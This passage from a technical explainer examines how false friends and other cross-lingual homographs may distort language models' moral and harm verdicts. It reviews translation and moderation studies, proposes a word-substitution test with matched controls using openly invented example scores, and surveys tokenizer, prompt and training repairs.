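| Values learned from each language's texts | On questions that divide the speakers of the two languages | Nothing that only clarifies the words |
| Random variation | On close calls, in both directions | Averaging over many runs |

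A general shift, such as greater leniency in Chinese, is poor evidence of lexical interference, because most dilemmas should contain no colliding word. But a colliding word in the instructions could affect every verdict. For example, a model that translates "asshole" into a harsher Chinese insult might apply it less often. This is less likely in Li and colleagues' experiment, because they explained the term in their instructions as someone who "acted wrongly".

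Weaker comprehension is a well-supported explanation for some languages. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had a model adapt English dilemmas to five other languages and cultures, and native speakers then revised them. An American company might become a Korean one, for instance. The models tested had to judge each dilemma from the point of view of a described character, so their own values shouldn't have mattered. Three small models still scored 11 to 16 points lower in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish. One model's Malay score rose by 13 points after further training on its own successful reasoning. This training didn't target vocabulary, so unfamiliar words probably weren't the only problem.

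Translation also changes some dilemmas. One Reddit writer complained about a sister-in-law who lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills. The Chinese version of this sentence adds that the woman is about sixty and "lies flat", slang for refusing to strive. Both details could make a reader less sympathetic to her. When Li and colleagues used Google Translate instead, the difference in severity between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points, although the reduction could be due to chance. The reasoning language still affected average severity about twice as much as the story language did.

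Good translation tools probably don't introduce enough errors to explain most of the changed verdicts. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish. In a sample of about 2,000, 94.6% had no detectable problem, 3.9% had minor problems such as a softened tone, and 1.5% had errors, including reversed meanings. Claude also graded the translations, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes. Classifiers trained to detect moral themes did almost as well on the Polish posts as on the English ones.

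A suitable translation can also carry its own risk. Skórski's instructions gave *kurwa* as the Polish for "wtf". It fits the tone but means "whore", so a model that took it literally could mistake an outburst for an insult to a woman, as with the Italian *porca puttana*.

Evidence on safety training is mostly indirect, because developers rarely publish the data. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) reports how well models' answers suited Arab users for 1,623 Arabic prompts and their English and Chinese versions. Gemini 3.1's average fell from 3.92 out of 5 in Arabic to 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. Gemini is surely proficient in English, so weak comprehension can't explain the drop. It may have learned Arab norms mainly from Arabic examples, or it may treat an English prompt as a sign that the user wants an answer for English speakers.

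The idea that models absorb values from each language's texts has mixed support. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six leading models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, to see whether they tolerate acts such as bribery or tax evasion more in the languages of countries with unreliable institutions. When a dilemma stated the institutional problem openly, verdicts varied no more between languages than for dilemmas about private conflicts. When the problem was only implied, verdicts varied more than for private conflicts, but the planned comparison with the open version was not statistically significant. The differences matched the countries' institutions only after Powdthavee left out Chinese. They were also small, with a standard deviation between languages of at most 0.34 on a five-point scale for the implied dilemmas.

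In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude became more collectivist when users wrote in their native language, while Gemini put more emphasis on personal autonomy. If the models' values came from texts alone, both should have changed in the same direction, so either the developers' training choices matter too or the models interpret the choice of language differently. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese and found no significant difference for most of the models and cultural values it measured.

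Random variation could account for many of the changes in individual verdicts. Li and colleagues ran each model only once, at a setting meant to make its answers repeatable, and didn't test how often verdicts change when an English story is reworded in English. Without that comparison, the 12 to 28% of verdicts that changed can't be attributed entirely to language. Changing the language of the story and changing the language of the reasoning often altered the verdicts on the same stories, as one would expect if those stories were close calls where almost any change could alter the verdict.

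### How much could interference explain?

None of these studies counted colliding words, so the first section's arithmetic needs invented numbers here too. If 10% of dilemmas contain a colliding word, a model misreads 40% of those, and half of the misreadings change the verdict, interference alters

$$0.10 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.02$$

or 2% of verdicts. Li and colleagues found that changing the story's language altered 12 to 28%, so interference would account for between a fourteenth and a sixth of the changes. It would account for about a tenth of the 18 to 21% that Farid and colleagues found. Even if the model misread every colliding word and every misreading changed the verdict, the total would be only 10%. To explain half of a 20% difference with the other two numbers unchanged, every second dilemma would need to contain a colliding word.

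The share of misreadings that change the verdict is the least certain of the three inputs. Researchers could count colliding words with the help of dictionaries and native speakers, and tests of false friends give at least a rough idea of how often models misread them. But none of the moral-dilemma studies linked a misread word to a verdict. Interference would alter 0.2% of verdicts if 5% of misreadings changed the verdict, and 4% if all of them did.

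Look-alike words can hardly affect most of these comparisons, because Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Russian don't share an alphabet with English. Spanish does, but its verdicts weren't consistently further from the English ones than the Chinese verdicts were. On the dilemmas from English, the Spanish verdicts differed from the English ones in 18% of cases and the Chinese verdicts in 21%. On the dilemmas from Chinese, the figures were 20% and 18%. This is only slight evidence against look-alikes as a major cause, because models also have plenty of Spanish to learn from and the two languages share many cognates.

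Tests that use translated dilemmas may miss some lexical collisions. Suppose an English story calls a dead man a martyr and the Arabic translation uses *shaheed*. A model that treats the two words as equivalent will probably give the same verdict in both languages, and a researcher who counts disagreements will see no problem. A model that knows the wider meaning of *shaheed* may judge the Arabic story differently and appear inconsistent. Agreement between languages therefore doesn't show that a model has understood both versions.

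An average over long stories may also understate the risk in short texts. A Reddit story describes what people did and why, so a model that misreads one word can correct the mistake from context, or the other details can outweigh it. In a one-line comment, an apparent insult may be the only reason for the verdict. Short texts are less likely to contain a colliding word, but misreading one is probably more likely to change the verdict than it would be in a long story.

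Colliding words can also be far more common in some fields than in everyday dilemmas. If moderators send a model only posts that contain *shaheed*, the share of posts with a colliding word rises from 10% to 100%. With the other two invented numbers unchanged, interference would alter 20% of the verdicts. Testing the model on stories about weddings, house guests and unpaid bills would reveal almost nothing about that problem.

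## How to test whether a word caused the error

Researchers can test whether one word changed a verdict by replacing only that word and having the model judge the sentence again. In German, *Er traf sie im Gang* means "He met her in the corridor". A model influenced by English *gang* might take this for a meeting among criminals. *Flur* also means "corridor" but has no English look-alike, so a German reader should find *Er traf sie im Flur* just as harmless. If the model judges the first sentence more harshly, *Gang* is the likely reason. The replacement conveys the right meaning without an explanation, so it can be used instead of the explanation in the definition of a value error.

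### Choosing words and sentences

The two meanings of each test word must differ in moral weight, because otherwise a misreading could hardly change the verdict. Researchers can look for such words in lists of insults. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful terms, draws on several, including HurtLex, a multilingual list of 8,228 derogatory words. It also gives a prompt for having a model separate out words with both an offensive and a harmless meaning. That prompt compares meanings within one language, so researchers would still have to look up each insult in a dictionary of the other language. Insult lists also omit words like *Gift*, whose English meaning is pleasant. Dictionaries of false friends contain these, and native speakers can rate how good or bad each meaning is.

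A suitable replacement word can be hard to find. German *Rat* means "advice", and so does *Ratschlag*, but a tokenizer may split *Ratschlag* into *Rat* and *schlag*, which would leave the token being tested in place. *Tipp* is better, since its English look-alike *tip* has the same meaning. *Büchse* is an obvious synonym for *Dose* ("can"), but it can also mean "rifle". *Gift* ("poison") has no everyday synonym, and *Arsen* ("arsenic") is only one kind of poison.

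The test sentences should allow both meanings, or the context will correct the misreading before the test can detect it. The Dutch sentences that Škrjanec and colleagues used meet this condition, because their opening words gave little hint of what would follow. Such sentences show whether interference can happen, but to estimate how often it does, researchers also need sentences that native speakers wrote for ordinary purposes.

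Even a good synonym changes a sentence slightly, so the test needs control words with no English look-alike. For *Gang*, the control could be *Er traf sie im Wald* ("He met her in the forest"), with *Forst* replacing *Wald*. Škrjanec and colleagues matched their controls to the false friends in length and frequency. Frequency matters because a word that also appears in English text can be more familiar to a model, which could affect the model's answers even if it never confuses the two meanings.

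### The interference effect

Let $y(w)$ be the model's harm score for a sentence with the word $w$, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very harmful). Call the homograph $h$, its replacement $h'$, the control word $c$ and the control's replacement $c'$. The interference effect for one homograph is

$$I = d\,\bigl\{[y(h)-y(h')]-[y(c)-y(c')]\bigr\}.$$

The factor $d$ is 1 if the English meaning would make the sentence worse and −1 if it would make the sentence better, so a positive effect always means that the verdict moved towards the English meaning. Each control takes the same $d$ as its homograph.

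The scores in this table are invented. The English meanings of *Rat*, *Gang* and *Dose* (as in a dose of a drug) would make their sentences worse, while those of *Gift*, *Brand* and *List* would make theirs better. In German, *List* means "trick", as in *Mit einer List bekam er ihr Geld* ("He used a trick to get her money").

| Word | Replacement | Score with word | Score with replacement | Shift towards English | Control's shift | Effect |
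|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rat* (advice) | *Tipp* | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *Gang* (corridor) | *Flur* | 30 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| *Dose* (can) | *Konserve* | 26 | 9 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| *Gift* (poison) | *Arsen* | 88 | 94 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| *Brand* (fire) | *Feuer* | 80 | 83 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| *List* (trick) | *Trick* | 41 | 65 | 24 | 6 | 18 |

The homographs shift by 12 points on average and the controls by 3, so the average effect is 9 points. Without the factor $d$, the harsher and milder verdicts would nearly cancel out, and the homographs' average shift would be only 1 point.

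Six words are very few, and their effects vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.9. Dividing this by $\sqrt{6}$ gives a standard error of 3.2. For six values, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side:

$$9 \pm 2.57 \times 3.2 \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 17.3$$

The effect is probably real, but it could be tiny or very large. Running each sentence a hundred times wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between words. If other words varied as much as these, researchers would need about 60 homographs to narrow the margin of error to 2 points.

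The average effect can be 9 points even when few verdicts are wrong. If the model calls everything above 50 harmful, only the label for the sentence with *List* changes, from harmless to harmful. Researchers should report both the average shift and the share of labels that changed.

### Testing the reading separately

The second step tests meaning separately, because a shift in the score doesn't prove that the model misread the word. In a new conversation, the model gets the same sentence and a question that doesn't repeat the word, such as where the two people met. The options could be a corridor, a criminal gang and a shop. If the model often chooses the gang, interference from English is a likely cause. If it chooses the shop as often as the gang, its German is probably too weak.

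Letting the model answer freely keeps the wrong meaning out of the prompt, but someone has to interpret the answers. Tanwar and colleagues did this for sentences with misplaced homographs. Two linguists assigned each answer to one of the two meanings or to "other", and a third settled disagreements. About 8% of the answers matched neither meaning.

If the invented model misreads only *Gang* and *List*, the average effect is 17 points for those two words and 5 points for the other four. We would expect this pattern if misreadings change verdicts. But with only six words, the difference could be chance, and a confusing sentence might cause both a misreading and an odd verdict. Testing whether the model also understands the control words would show whether misreadings go with odd verdicts even without a look-alike.

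*Dose* doesn't fit the pattern, because the model reads it correctly but its verdict still shifts by 14 points. The English word's association with drugs may have influenced the verdict even though the model identified the object as a can. Or *Konserve*, which suggests tinned food, may sound more innocent than *Dose*. The model may also have misread the word when it judged the sentence and read it correctly when it answered the question.

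### Why a reported meaning may be misleading

That last possibility affects every sense test, because a question about meaning adds text, and the model computes its answer from the old and new text together. The question may direct attention to a word that had little influence on the verdict, or prompt the model to use dictionary knowledge that it hadn't applied when producing the verdict. If the question follows in the same conversation, the text also includes the model's verdict. After answering that the woman with the *Gift* was kind, a model may define *Gift* as "present" because that fits its earlier answer.

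Asking about the meaning first has the opposite problem, since the answer can influence the verdict. A model that has just written "poison" will probably judge the sentence as if it were about poison. Researchers should ask for the verdict and the meaning in separate conversations and compare how often each answer occurs. This can show whether sentences the model often misreads also tend to get different verdicts, but not what the model understood on a particular occasion.

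A model that fails a definition test may still have read the word correctly in a sentence. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models can tell when a technical term is in the wrong context but can't reliably judge definitions of it. They even rejected some correct definitions.

Asking the model to explain its verdict is of limited help. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) used simple classifiers to find words that predict a text's correct label, then checked whether language models' explanations mentioned them. Explanations of correct answers mentioned more words that supported the correct label, while explanations of wrong answers mentioned more words that pointed away from it. An explanation that mentions a "present" is therefore a reason to look more closely at *Gift*. But the cue words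 came from separate classifiers, so the match doesn't show that the language models relied on them.

### Explaining the word

The most direct test is to tell the model what the word means and see whether its verdict changes. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli et al., 2026) presents a hate-speech detector that uses such explanations in English, French and Greek. When the detector finds a listed word, it gives a language model a description of all the word's meanings, and the model decides whether the writer used it offensively. The Greek word *adelfí*, for example, means "sister" or "nun" but is also an insult for a gay man. A second check uses a language model without the word list. In a human evaluation, the combined system did better than language models alone.

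This doesn't show that the models misread the words without the descriptions. A description also draws attention to a word and signals that it can be offensive. The system also flags a text if either check does, so the descriptions can add flags but can't remove a false alarm from the second check. To test for value errors, researchers would have to compare one model's verdicts with and without neutral explanations of the words, and do the same for the control words.

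An unchanged verdict is also hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the explanation. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gave models correct and incorrect definitions of labels, including hate speech labels. Mistral-7B was highly sensitive to whether the definitions were correct, but Phi-3's score changed by less than 5% in some comparisons. One check is to give the model a deliberately false definition. If the verdict still doesn't change, the test provides little evidence about how the model read the word.

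Even a model that follows an explanation may not do so completely. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with a subtraction much like the one above. One prompt defined *doctor* as "forest" and then had the model complete "a word related to 'doctor' is". The right answer was *forest*, and the tempting one was *hospital*. Control prompts defined a bland word such as *class* as "forest" instead. If $P$ is the probability of an answer, the model's preference for the right one is

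$$S = \log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital}).$$

In one version of Google's Gemma-2-2B, $S$ averaged 16.64 with six bland words but was only 8.03 with *doctor*, so the familiar meaning lowered $S$ by 8.61. *Forest* was still about 3,000 times as likely as *hospital*, so a test that only scored answers as right or wrong would have missed the effect. In each of the 11 models, the familiar meaning lowered $S$ by an average of between 1.31 and 2.71, which reduced the odds of the right answer by a factor of roughly 4 to 15.

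Comparing verdicts before and after an explanation will understate interference if the explanation leaves some of the English influence in place. The remaining influence should be weaker for real homographs than in Wang's study, because models have learned from German text that *Gift* means "poison" but hadn't learned from any text that a doctor is a forest. Wang studied only English words and models of up to nine billion parameters, and didn't test value judgments.

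### Changing the script or the language

Another way to separate two look-alike words is to respell one of them. But an unfamiliar spelling can itself cause errors, as it probably did when Liang and colleagues rewrote Arabic and Hebrew words in Latin letters and phonetic symbols. Respelling the control words too would show how much of the change comes from unfamiliarity.

Serbian would be a better language for this test because it is normally written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. *Brat* means "brother" in Serbian but a badly behaved child in English, while the Cyrillic spelling, *брат*, doesn't look like the English word. If a model judged a sentence about somebody's *brat* more harshly in Latin letters, and control words showed no such difference, the English meaning would be the likely cause. Getting the same judgment in both alphabets would be weaker evidence against English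 interference, because a model could still connect *брат* with *brat* through pronunciation.

Nogara and colleagues found that German tweets scored higher for toxicity than their English translations. The language affected the score, but their separate analysis of words didn't identify any that caused the gap. Translation changes the words, the grammar and often the tone, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a single word. Researchers could narrow down the cause by checking whether the gap is larger for tweets that contain a particular look-alike than for otherwise similar tweets. As with translated dilemmas, finding no such difference wouldn't rule out interference.

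Some researchers sort a system's mistakes by hand instead. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, puts harmless words that look like slurs in the same category as slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. The study also marks the words that contributed most to a decision. These markings can show that *Gang* was the reason for a harsh verdict, but not whether the harshness came from English.

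### Looking inside the model

Kallini and colleagues ranked shared tokens by how differently two languages use them. Such a ranking is useful for finding words to test, but many differences in use don't matter morally. The ranking also depends on another multilingual model, XLM-R, which has one embedding for each shared token. If English has distorted that model's representation of a German word, the two uses will look more alike than they are. The method could therefore miss some of the words with the strongest interference.

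A probe extracts information from a model's internal numbers while the model processes a sentence. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) compares the numbers for a word in context with those for dictionary definitions and picks the closest match. For *article* in "read the article by Caleb Nelson", the closest match was the definition "a piece of nonfiction writing". The same method could show whether *Gift* is closer to "poison" or "present" at each layer, without asking the model a question that might change how it interprets the word.

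But information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. In another example from the same study, strengthening one of the internal meanings of *article* by 20% raised the combined probability of related next words, such as *essay* and *piece*, by only 0.0000004. A probe that compares models also needs a baseline for chance differences, like the one Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted.

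Researchers can test what a representation does through activation patching, in which they copy internal numbers from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tried this on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, as it translated single words. When asked to translate French *tour* into English, the model just copied the word. The researchers then averaged the numbers for the concept "tower" from translations between other languages and inserted the result while the model was translating a different French word, and the model answered "tower".

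This is the closest published example of correcting a look-alike inside the model, but it doesn't show a misread word being repaired, because the patched model wasn't translating *tour*. Copying *tour* wasn't necessarily a misreading either, since the French word can also mean a tour, depending on its gender. Similarly, the model translated Spanish *mañana* as "morning" but answered "tomorrow" when given the averaged numbers for that concept, and both are correct. Averaging over several languages seems to favour the meaning they share.

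A patch can also work for the wrong reason. In *Can you map it to English?* (2025), a model got a French multiple-choice question wrong, and numbers from an unrelated English question whose correct answer was also B repaired its answer. The patch must have carried something other than the meaning of the French question, perhaps the choice of B. The researchers therefore compare the success of patches from equivalent questions with that of patches from unrelated ones.

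The same comparison would work for value judgments. If $y_p$ is the harm score after a patch, the share of the error that the patch removes is

$$R = \frac{y_p - y(h)}{y(h') - y(h)}.$$

In the invented data, the sentence with *List* scored 41 and the one with *Trick* scored 65. Suppose inserting the numbers for *Trick* at the word *List* raises the score from 41 to 60. Then $R$ is $19/24$, or 79%. If numbers from an unrelated sentence raise the score only to 45, $R$ is 17%, and most of the repair depends on the right meaning. Wang used a similar measure in five small models. Patching the defined word, its new meaning and the later question about it removed 92 to 106% of the interference. When Wang took only the numbers for the new meaning from a different example, the repair was worse in all 142 cases.

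### Tone, judges and disagreement

The controls remove the average effect of using a synonym, but not the difference in tone between a particular pair of words. *Tipp* is more casual than *Rat*, and a model may judge casual advice differently. Using several synonyms for each word makes the result depend less on any one of them. Researchers can also ask native speakers to rate both versions, and exclude pairs that the speakers rate differently. Another check is to run the sentences through a model trained only on German. If it also scores *Gang* higher than *Flur*, the difference probably comes from German usage. This check is useful only if the model is good enough at German, and its training text will almost certainly contain some English.

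A language model used to grade the answers may have the same English bias as the model being tested. If it also takes *Gift* for a present, it will mark the misreading as correct. The judge models that Badanin and colleagues used probably shared some mistakes. The substitution test needs no judge when the verdicts are scores or fixed labels. For the test of meaning, people who speak the language should check at least a sample of the answers.

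Native speakers disagree too, especially about offence. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of three communities assess posts containing slurs used against them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.21, 0.15 and 0.06 for the three slurs. The groups were small and the posts gave little context, but better instructions alone would probably not remove so much disagreement.

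The substitution test compares two verdicts by the same model, so unlike ordinary tests of moderation, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post deserves removal. Native speakers only have to agree on what the word means, which of its two meanings is worse, and whether the replacement is about as offensive as the original. They should agree easily on *Gang* and *Flur*. Agreement is much harder for slurs, because one speaker may accept a synonym that another finds insulting, so slurs may have to be left out of the test.

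### Has anyone run the whole test?

No published study seems to have combined homographs, matched controls, a test of meaning and a value judgment, though existing studies each cover part of this design.

| Method | Published example | Tests the reading | Tests a value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control words | Škrjanec and colleagues | Indirectly | No |
| Questions about meaning | Tanwar and colleagues | Yes | No |
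| Explicit definitions | Liartis and colleagues | Not separately | Yes |
| Change of script | Liang and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Comparison with a translation | Nogara and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Ranking of shared tokens | Kallini and colleagues | Indirectly | No |
| Internal probe | *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* | Yes | No |
| Internal intervention | Körner and colleagues | Indirectly | No |

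Liartis and colleagues come closest to testing meaning and verdict together, but their words are ambiguous within one language, and the model settles both the meaning and the verdict in a single answer. The complete test would require no new technique, and the substitution and meaning tests don't need access to a model's internals. The main work would be finding enough homographs whose meanings differ in moral weight and that have a suitable synonym, which may be impossible for some pairs of languages.

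## Ways to repair the error and what each costs

Once a test has traced a wrong verdict to one word, a developer can change the vocabulary so that the German and English words no longer share an entry, or train the model to read the word correctly. Someone without access to the model can explain the word in the prompt. Another option is to leave the misreading in place and correct the verdict itself. Most studies of these repairs measured something other than value judgments, so the repairs' benefit for value errors is largely inferred.

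### Separate entries for clashing words

The most targeted change to a vocabulary separates only the words on a list $C$ of false friends and lets the languages share everything else. A word $w$ in language $\ell$ then gets the entry

$$\text{entry}(w,\ell) = \begin{cases} (w,\ell) & \text{if } w \in C \\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Dutch-English model that shared cognates but not false friends came close to this design. Škrjanec and colleagues had 511 false friends on their list. An extra entry for each adds 511 × 768, or about 390,000, numbers to a model with more than 85 million, so the entries need little extra memory. But people had to compile the list, it covers only one pair of languages, and the new entries are useless until the model has been trained with them.

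Software could help with the list. *A Computational Approach to Measuring the Semantic Divergence of Cognates* (2020) treats a word $w$ and its look-alike $c$ as false friends if some other word $v$ in the second language is closer in meaning to $w$:

$$\text{sim}(w,v) > \text{sim}(w,c)$$

German *Gift* should be closer to English *poison* than to English *gift*, so the method would flag the look-alikes and suggest *poison* as the right translation. This works only if the look-alikes have separate embeddings. The method also finds differences in meaning that don't matter morally, so someone would still have to pick out the ones that do.

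Separating so few words should reduce accuracy only slightly. When Kallini and colleagues let two languages share only the tokens with the most similar meanings, the results did not differ significantly from full sharing in seven of eleven tests. However, *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages* (Patil, Talukdar and Sarawagi, 2022) reports that removing all overlap between two related languages lowered scores for recognising names from 58% to 17%.

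### Why the language must be known first

The tokenizer has to choose between the German and English entries for *Gift* before the model has processed any of the sentence, so something other than the model must identify the language.

A single language label for a whole sentence fails when the sentence mixes languages. In *Im Gift Shop gab es kein Gift* ("There was no poison in the gift shop"), the first *Gift* is English and the second is German for "poison", so either label is wrong for one of them. Each word needs its own label. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, trained a small model to do this for 111 combinations of language and script. On one set of mixed texts, it labelled 98.0% of words correctly for German and English, but only 83.3% for Danish and English.

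These averages may overstate its accuracy on look-alikes. If one word in fifty is a look-alike, a program could get every one of them wrong and still score 98%. Alphabets distinguish only some pairs of languages. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) could separate English from languages in other scripts by their characters, but needed a statistical language detector for Spanish, French and Toba Batak. Even the human annotators for *EnTaCs* (2026), a study of mixed English and Tamil, couldn't always tell from the sentence whether *mass* was English or romanised Tamil.

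Separating entries by language does not resolve the ambiguity that loanwords create within a language. German has borrowed *Gang* from English, so *Er ist in einer Gang* means "He is in a gang", but *Gang* is also the German word for a corridor. The correct label is "German" in both cases, so the German entry has to cover both meanings. Separation also makes the borrowed word harder to learn, because English sentences about gangs no longer contribute to that entry. A developer could send loanwords to the English entry instead, but the program would then have to distinguish the two meanings, which is the task the model was meant to do.

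Names need a separate rule. Škrjanec and colleagues used a program to find names before training, then let both languages share the entries for them. If such a program missed that the first word of *Brand löschte den Brand* ("Brand put out the fire") is a surname, that word would get the entry for "fire". Capital letters don't help, because German capitalises common nouns too.

A wrong label can do more harm than a shared entry. In the averaging example, the shared entry for *Gift* started at +0.8 on the pleasantness scale, and the German meaning belonged at −1. With separate entries, a correctly labelled German *Gift* starts at −1 and needs no correction. A mislabelled one starts at +1, so the context has to move it by 2.0 instead of 1.8. Separate entries therefore help most words a great deal but make the error slightly worse for mislabelled ones.

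### One vocabulary per language, or per group of languages

Developers have redesigned vocabularies for years, mainly because vocabularies pooled across languages split words from smaller languages into too many pieces. In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) built a separate 8,000-entry tokenizer for each of 21 languages, then combined the 21 lists and kept one copy of every string. This reduced the total from 168,000 entries to 119,716, and any word on both the English and the German list still had a single entry. Altıntaş and Raffel note that such shared entries could cause interference and leave the question to future work.

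Their models, with about a billion parameters apart from the embeddings, did better in 18 of the 21 languages than a model that used the Llama 3 tokenizer. Each took about four days to train on eight H100 processors. The models depend on correct language labels. On Chinese questions with some English mixed in, accuracy was 85% with the Chinese tokenizer and 43% with the English one. For Turkish, it was 72% with the Turkish tokenizer and 40% with the English one. Using a program to guess each question's main language and pick the tokenizer did as well as using the better of the two. These losses come from splitting words in unfamiliar places, so they don't show what happens when a word gets the entry for the wrong meaning.

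Chung, Garrette and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies*, sorted 104 languages into eight groups with similar vocabularies, built one vocabulary for each group, and merged the eight. Scores for finding short answers to questions rose from 55.6 with a single pooled vocabulary to 58.5, with no increase in model size. Giving each language its own vocabulary yielded only 55.5. The clustered method also removed some accidental sharing between languages. The pooled vocabulary had split the Swahili adverb *lazima* into *la*, which is also an article in French and Spanish, and *zima*. The clustered vocabulary kept the word whole.

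But this doesn't help with whole words that look alike. Although German and English were in different groups, merging the lists would give *Gift* one entry again. *XLM-V* (Liang, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach with a vocabulary of a million tokens, and put English, German, Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog in one group. Those languages account for most of the false friends discussed here. XLM-V beat its predecessor by an average of 3.5 points across seven tests, but each training step took 2.5 times as long as with 250,000 tokens.

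A less demanding option keeps the vocabulary and changes only how the tokenizer splits words. In German *Rathaus* ("city hall"), a tokenizer built mostly on English joins the *t* and the *h* first, because *th* is common in English, and can no longer produce *Rat* and *haus*. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each token is in each language and chooses the most probable split, without needing a language label. Its splits matched word parts better, but only one of nine differences in grammatical accuracy was statistically significant after further training. For look-alikes, the better split could even make the error worse, since *Rat* at the start of *Rathaus* is the same string as the English word for the rodent.

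### Sharing entries by meaning

If sharing tokens by spelling is the problem, a developer could share them by meaning instead. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) starts from an English vocabulary, translates its whole words into each of the other languages, and aligns the translations with the English words. German *Gift* would correspond to English *poison*, and *Geschenk* to *gift*. On average, 61% of all tokens had a counterpart. The model also receives a language marker, such as [JV] for Javanese, so this method also requires knowing the language of the text.

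Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Tomato, Tomahto, Tomate*, went further and merged words within and across languages. They grouped words with similar embeddings in the vocabulary of mBERT, an older multilingual model, and replaced the embeddings in each group with their average. With the number of groups set to 5% of the original vocabulary size, and after some further training, the model kept more than 90% of its performance on four classification tasks.

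Merging can't repair a homograph. *Gift* has a single entry before merging, so all its uses go into the same group, either with words for presents or with words for poisons. Merging also treats near-equivalents as exact equivalents. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can still roughly follow a sentence about "rotted tomatoes" if it says "wrong tomatoes", and that some of their groups contain loosely related or unrelated words. A value judgment can depend on that kind of difference. If *shaheed* and "martyr" shared an entry, the lexical collision would be built into the vocabulary, and only context could separate their meanings.

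### Bytes, sounds and ciphers

A model that reads bytes receives *Gift* as four numbers, 71, 105, 102 and 116, one for each letter, instead of a single token. The embedding for 71 is the same for every capital G, whether in *Gott* or *Glasgow*, so it can't favor the meaning "present" or "poison". The model has to combine the letters into a word in its layers. But the numbers are the same in German and English text, so the shared spelling remains, as it does in Perspective's byte-based model.

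Reading bytes is also slow. If bytes take up four times as many positions, a standard model makes up to sixteen times as many comparisons between positions, unless it first combines the bytes into larger blocks.

Changing the spelling separates some look-alikes. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* compared ordinary spelling with Latin letters, phonetic symbols and a cipher, using 16 models trained from scratch. Latin letters worked best in 11 of 12 settings, but they increase the number of look-alikes. Phonetic symbols distinguish words that sound different, so German *die* and the English verb would get different spellings. They would not separate German and English *Gift*, which sound almost the same. They also split *hotel*, which should keep a shared spelling, into *otel* in Spanish and *howtel* in English.

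The cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, which differs for each language. With a shift of four for English and seven for German, *gift* becomes *kmjx* in English and *npma* in German. In a group of similar languages written in Latin letters, the cipher lowered the score for recognising names only from 0.85 to 0.82 for languages the model had already been trained on. But the researchers trained the models further in each test language, so the models relied little on training in other languages. The score would probably fall much more for a multilingual model that has to apply its English training to German.

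### Telling the model what the word means

Users can't change the vocabulary, but they can help the model interpret the text. The easiest way is to add a sentence such as "The following comment is in German." This adds a few tokens and should be most useful for short texts, where the language may be unclear. It helps little with mixed-language sentences, and it can mislead the model if the label is too coarse, as with a message from Riau in which *budak* means "child".

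A definition is more specific. A program checks each text against a list of risky words and adds a note such as "*Gift* here means poison." In a model that reads from left to right, the note should come before the text so that it can influence how the model reads *Gift*.

*Explain the Flag*, the closest test on value judgments, didn't isolate the effect of its word descriptions. Wang's experiments suggest that defining a word may leave some of its familiar meaning in place.

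Notes can also do damage, because the list may give the wrong meaning or make a harmless word seem suspicious. In the first section's example, 5% of texts contained a word at risk, and interference changed 0.5% of all verdicts. If notes repair 80% of those errors, they correct 0.4% of verdicts. If they also spoil the verdict for 1% of the texts that receive a note, that is 0.05% of all verdicts, and the notes are clearly worthwhile. With a stronger model that misreads only 1% of the risky words, instead of 20%, the notes would correct 0.02% of verdicts and still spoil 0.05%. These figures are invented, but a list that helped an old model could harm a new one in this way, so it should be tested again. Giving all the meanings of a word and letting the model choose would reduce the damage from wrong notes.

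More context can help too, such as the comment a user was replying to. Liang and colleagues found that example sentences helped the strongest models on SemCog Bench and hurt some small ones. But a longer extract adds facts as well as clues to the word's meaning. If a moderator includes the earlier comment and the verdict changes, the new facts may be the reason.

Adding worked examples to the prompt seems less promising. Tanwar and colleagues reported low scores for homographs even though their prompts already included labelled pairs, such as English *land* and French *Lande* ("moor") with the answer "False".

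### Training on contrasting sentences

A developer can put such contrasts into the training instead. Take three sentences: one with German *Gift*, one with English *poison* and one with English *gift*. Training should bring the model's representation of the German word closer to *poison* and push it away from *gift*. A standard way to do this is to minimise

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + e^{s_g/\tau}},$$

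where $s_p$ and $s_g$ are the German word's similarities to *poison* and *gift*, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With $\tau = 0.1$, a model that puts *Gift* closer to the present ($s_p = 0.4$, $s_g = 0.6$) has a loss of 2.13. If training changes the similarities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.02.

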